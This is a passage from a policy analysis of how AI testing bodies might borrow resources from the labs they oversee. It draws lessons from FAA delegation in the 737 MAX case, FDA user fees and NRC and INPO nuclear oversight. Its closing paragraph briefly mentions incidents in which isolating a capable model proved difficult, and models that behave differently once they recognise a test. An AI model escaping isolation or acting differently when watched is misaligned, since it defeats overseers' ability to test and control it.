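The main drawback is that the centre would test its own department's suppliers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have pledged a combined $500 million to the Genesis Mission. If the centre found a serious fault in one of their models, the energy secretary might prefer to have it fixed quietly than to issue a public warning that could interrupt hundreds of research projects. This could happen without any threat from the lab, because officials who rely on a company's help can come to see confronting it as impractical, as Stone's account of drifting agendas would predict.

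The department does not depend heavily on any single lab. OpenAI's pledge is about 8% of the October total, and researchers can choose among several models on the platform. The department could replace one lab more easily than it could act on a weakness they all share.

The government has shown that it will cut off a supplier the Energy Department's scientists rely on. When Trump issued his order in February, Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which has nearly 10,000 employees, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). But he issued the order in a dispute over military use, so it is weak evidence that Energy officials would publicise a bad test result against their own interests.

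The Commerce Department, which now houses the centre, also promotes American technology, so the centre would not be leaving an independent home. But the Energy Department's history should worry supporters of the move. One of its predecessors, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split those jobs because many people doubted that one agency could do both.

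If Congress moved the centre, it could reduce the conflict by giving the centre a separate budget and its own right to publish, and by banning the use of Genesis credits for tests. The NNSA already has some legal autonomy within the Energy Department and could serve as a model. A simpler option is to leave the centre where it is and have the department lend it specialists and computing time. Experts from other agencies can already join the centre's evaluations, so the centre could get much of the benefit of moving without answering to an energy secretary who also needs the labs' help.

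## What happened when older regulators borrowed resources

For decades, regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power have depended on the companies they oversee. In the United States, the aviation regulator borrows manufacturers' expertise, the drug regulator collects much of its money from drug makers, and the nuclear regulator keeps inspectors inside the companies' plants. All three have had long periods of success and some serious failures.

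### How the aviation regulator delegates certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every US-built airliner before airlines can use it. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has authorised some of the industry's engineers to act on its behalf. Regulators in other countries do the same. The manufacturer produces evidence that a design meets the rules, an authorised employee checks it for the FAA, and the FAA is responsible for reviewing the riskiest work and issuing the certificate.

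*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how this system changed. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it set up a programme that authorises companies to choose and manage the people who act for the FAA.

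Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 of these designees, who normally had to go through its managers and advisers to reach the FAA's experts. The FAA wanted fewer inquiries from them, and it intended companies to handle well-understood, low-risk work while its own engineers concentrated on designs that were new or critical to safety.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. In 2013 the agency delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%).

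Two of the new aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which Boeing had added because the MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS activated repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

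Some designees had information that might have changed the FAA's decisions. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of the four designees who knew about the test told the FAA.

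In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training, and a designee agreed. In 2016 a designee raised concerns inside Boeing, but not with the FAA, about repeated MCAS activations and faulty sensor readings, which later contributed to both crashes. Some of these omissions broke no rule, because designees had no general duty to report everything relevant to safety.

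The FAA also missed a major change to MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that made the system more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, FAA officials let Boeing remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. They did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

Boeing had evidence at the time that its designees were under pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA managers felt pressure too, and in some cases they sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, including in disputes over the MAX's rudder cables and the Boeing 787's lightning protection.

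The international review of the 737 MAX's certification found that the FAA's oversight office for Boeing had 24 engineers, only six of them senior. Each engineer oversaw about 62 Boeing designees on average, in addition to doing their own certification work.

The inquiries emphasised different causes. The House staff called the FAA's failure regulatory capture. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, warned in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that complying with every rule does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe. The panel asked whether the delegation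 programme had stifled communication but took no position on delegation itself.

These explanations are compatible. A manager overruling the agency's engineers to help a manufacturer fits the definition of capture that Wei and colleagues use. Officials who approve a manual without knowing about a redesign may simply lack information.

US airlines also had an excellent safety record while the FAA delegated much of its certification work. Four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018, and US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The FAA could rely on long experience with most of the parts its designees approved, but it also delegated MCAS, which was the kind of new, safety-critical work it was supposed to keep.

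### The 2020 reform

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. The FAA also approves each new designee. Companies may not stop designees from contacting the agency, and managers who interfere with designees' work can face civil penalties.

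But designees still work for the manufacturer. In 2021, according to a Senate Commerce Committee report based on whistleblowers' accounts, the FAA was investigating continued undue pressure in the programme. An expert panel set up under the new law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation but managers could still affect designees' pay.

The FAA has always been able to deal with open resistance, because a manufacturer that refuses to cooperate gets no certificate. It grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months, and it limited Boeing's production after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024.

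But these powers did not help the FAA discover what Boeing's employees had not told it, and even after the first crash the agency was slow to use them. In a December 2018 analysis, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if left uncorrected. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after the second crash, when China, the EU and Canada had already acted.

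Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that Boeing also exerted inappropriate influence during the repairs, when the FAA ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### Drug makers' fees

By the early 1990s, drug makers and patients often waited two years or more for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to decide on a new medicine. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies and use the money to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA accepted goals of reviewing 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within six.

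A drug company pays the FDA a fee when it applies for approval, about $4.3 million in fiscal 2025 for an application with clinical data, and annual fees once its drugs are on the market. It owes the application fee even if the FDA rejects the drug. The FDA can collect these fees only if Congress keeps funding the agency above a set level, which limits how far the fees can replace tax money.

Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2020), in *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983–2018*, calculated that the fees drug companies pay the FDA rose from an average of $66 million a year in 1993–1997 to $820 million in 2013–2017. By 2018 the fees covered about 80% of the salaries of staff who review new drugs. They cover a smaller share of the FDA's human drug work as a whole, about two thirds according to the agency's budget summaries, because that work includes tasks other than reviewing new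 drugs.

The Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that the FDA's median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The extra staff may matter more than who paid for them. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2003) found that more FDA staff meant quicker decisions, whatever the source of the funding. Congress could therefore have bought much of the same improvement with taxes.

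### Did faster reviews make drugs less safe?

von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, links the FDA's dependence on fees to faster approvals but also to more drugs withdrawn for safety reasons. The research on safety is more divided than this suggests.

The simplest comparison is between drugs approved before and after the law. The Government Accountability Office found that companies later withdrew for safety reasons 3.1% of new drugs approved in 1985–1992 and 3.5% of those approved in 1993–2000. Each rate is based on a handful of withdrawals, so the small difference could easily be due to chance.

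Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, looked instead at when the FDA made its decisions. Approvals clustered just before the deadlines. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. The 95% confidence interval was 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect could be small or very large. FDA staff disputed the study's data in a letter to the journal, but Carpenter and colleagues (2012) found a similar pattern in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which also counted severe warnings and safety alerts.

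Studies of side effects disagree too. *The Risk We Bear* (Olson, 2008) found that drugs with shorter reviews had more reports of serious reactions. *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008) used similar reports and found no such relationship after accounting for other differences between drugs. Doctors report only some side effects, and the FDA reviews urgently needed drugs faster, so the effect of speed is hard to separate from the effects of the kind of drug and patient.

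Delay also harms patients who need a new medicine. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access under the law saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. Their extreme upper estimate of the harm, based on drugs that companies later withdrew, was 56,000 life-years. They estimated the benefits by converting economic gains into life-years, so those figures depend on more assumptions than a count of patients would.

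The evidence against tight deadlines is therefore stronger than the evidence against industry money. Deadlines can rush a decision even if taxpayers fund the reviewers. Charging companies a fee without setting deadlines would avoid that problem, although companies would have less reason to support the fee.

### What the fees paid for

For the first ten years, the law allowed the FDA to spend the fees only on reviewing drugs before approval, not on monitoring their safety afterwards. Congress relaxed this limit in 2002 and removed it in 2007. The FDA gained many more people to review drugs without a matching increase in people to monitor them once approved. This fits Stone's account of coalitions drifting towards well-funded tasks.

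The case of the painkiller Vioxx also exposed a weakness in the FDA's legal authority. In February 2001 outside advisers recommended that the FDA add evidence of heart risks to the drug's label, but the label did not change until April 2002, after long negotiations with its maker, Merck. At the time, the FDA could threaten to withdraw a drug but could not order a new warning. Merck took Vioxx off the market in 2004. Three years later Congress gave the FDA the power to require label changes and further safety studies.

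An individual drug company has little financial leverage over the FDA during a review, because it has already paid the application fee and needs approval before it can sell the drug. It must also supply the clinical evidence, which the FDA's reviewers can reanalyse. The FDA can therefore reject the drug even if the company fights the decision.

The industry as a whole has more influence because the fee law expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with drug makers. If Congress let the law lapse, the agency would lose most of its funding for reviewers. In 2022, when renewal was late, the FDA's commissioner warned that thousands of staff might receive layoff notices. The current law runs until September 2027. A permanent fee would remove this pressure, and drug makers would still fund the reviewers.

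### Inspectors inside nuclear plants

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. The NRC began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s. It usually assigns at least two to a plant. They check equipment, read logs, attend meetings and watch the control room, and they can call in specialists when they find something they don't understand.

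Resident inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) but depend on the plant for office space and access. Federal rules require the company to provide both, and inspectors must get the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff are not allowed to warn one another that an inspector is coming. Residents can stay at a site for up to seven years, which is long enough to get to know the plant but also to become close to the people who run it. The NRC requires them to move on partly to limit that risk.

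Inspectors can still miss problems when they are on site. In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Feinstein (1989) used records of violations to estimate how often inspectors missed them, and concluded that inspectors differed widely in how well they detected violations.

Resident NRC inspectors were stationed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years while acid leaked onto the top of its reactor vessel. In late 2001 NRC staff prepared an order to shut the plant by the end of the year so that its owner, FirstEnergy, could check for cracks. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring, and the NRC agreed to let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water.

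The NRC had the right to enter the plant and the power to close it, but did not use either in time. Its inspector general later concluded that a desire to reduce FirstEnergy's costs had strongly influenced the delay. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC misleading information about its earlier inspections, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

### Peer pressure after Three Mile Island

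In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nuclear utilities realised that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect its members.

About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of its own inspectors and experienced staff from other utilities. The team looks for good practice as well as compliance with NRC rules. INPO then grades the plant from one (best) to five. It doesn't publish the grades, but it shares them with the industry's leaders. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how INPO used meetings of chief executives to embarrass those whose plants performed poorly.

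The grades also affect companies' insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's assessments when setting premiums. Mutual insurance gives the companies a direct financial interest in one another's safety. Under a separate federal scheme for damage to the public, every reactor's owner can owe about $158 million after a serious accident at another company's plant.

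Peer pressure was not enough at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had repeatedly criticised the plant and its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, but management made few of the changes INPO wanted. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. In January 1988 INPO sent the company a severe report blaming its senior management. The chief executive soon retired, and the plant did not restart until 1989.

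INPO identified a management problem that checking compliance with ordinary rules might not have revealed, and it could speak to the board on behalf of the rest of the industry. Because the NRC had ordered a shutdown, ignoring INPO's advice was extremely expensive. Rees argues that INPO's influence depended on this public power. The NRC gained information and technical help from a private body but could still act without its permission.

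### How strong is the evidence from nuclear power?

US nuclear plants became more reliable after INPO's creation. Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year in the early 1980s to fewer than one. Plants produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s.

These trends are encouraging, but they don't show how much INPO contributed. Every plant joined at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and companies had a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns, all of which may also have contributed. The absence of another meltdown is even weaker evidence, because meltdowns are rare anyway.

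*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) provides some evidence for the commercial explanation. About half of US reactors were sold as states restructured their electricity markets. Hausman compared changes at these plants with changes at the others, using measures such as fires, emergency shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety improved after the sales. A reactor that stops unexpectedly earns nothing, so a profit-seeking owner may prevent some accidents without any peer pressure. However, the NRC and INPO oversaw both groups of plants throughout, so the result does not show that owners would have been as careful without them.

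### What transfers to frontier AI

The older industries have several advantages that AI regulators lack.

| | Aircraft, drugs and nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Changes slowly; the MAX took nearly five years to certify | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September |
| Evidence of failure | Crashes, side effects, emergency shutdowns | Incidents that labs may not disclose; tests that miss some abilities |
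| Past experience | Decades of flights, patients and reactor operation | A few years, with models that keep changing |
| Companies | Varies; more than 50 US nuclear plants, but only two large airliner makers | A handful of direct competitors |

Delegating expertise is therefore harder in AI. The FAA's original rule of delegating familiar work and keeping new work is sensible, but much of the important work on a frontier model is new. A government could let a lab run standard tests and keep the harder ones for its own staff, but it would need enough staff to notice when a supposedly routine change had made a model more dangerous, as the MCAS redesign did with the MAX. Similarly, von Knebel argues that temporary staff exchanges can increase a regulator's dependence if it doesn't build its own expertise at the same time.

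The reforms after the crashes transfer more easily to AI. A law could give a lab's safety staff a direct line to the regulator, require the lab to disclose internal test results, and punish managers who interfere. These protections would work even if no one knew how to measure a model's danger. They would have addressed several of the omissions at Boeing, though people may still keep quiet if they fear for their careers.

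Compulsory fees would also carry over to AI, whether modelled on those for drug review or on the EU's fee for supervising large platforms. The FDA's experience suggests that the fees should fund work both before and after release, and should not be tied to promises about review speed. A review deadline would be especially risky for AI because testers have no equivalent of a clinical trial with an agreed design and outcome. They may need more time when a model behaves unexpectedly.

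A nuclear inspector can learn a lot by walking around a plant, but a resident inspector at an AI lab would mainly need to see training runs, safety tests and the logs of models in internal use. Unlike the embedded evaluators that labs have promised, resident inspectors would have a legal right to be there, and the government would pay them. Placing two at each of five labs would take only ten people. The NRC can rotate inspectors among more than 50 plants, but an AI inspector might have only four other labs to move to, and people at each might hope to hire them.

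INPO would be the hardest to copy. American utilities mostly served separate areas when they founded it, so they lost few customers by sharing safety lessons. AI labs compete directly, and some safety information also reveals how their models work. In *Deep Water* (2011), the commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill proposed a body like INPO for offshore drilling, but noted that oil companies competed more than utilities did and had more technical secrets to protect. It also warned against giving the job to the industry's lobbying organisation, which would have had conflicting aims.

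Mutual insurance has a similar problem. If about 95 nuclear reactors each owed $158 million after an accident, the industry would provide about $15 billion. Five AI labs would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the same amount. Insurers also have no long record of AI accidents for setting premiums. A lab might even gain customers from a competitor's accident, although a severe accident could bring restrictions on every lab.

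AI regulators do have one technical advantage over nuclear regulators, because they can run the same model thousands of times in isolation, while nobody can repeatedly melt down a reactor to study the causes. With the right access, a government tester could repeat a lab's test on an exact copy of its model instead of relying on the lab's reported result. But the July incidents at UK AISI and OpenAI showed that isolating a capable model can be difficult. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently outside it.
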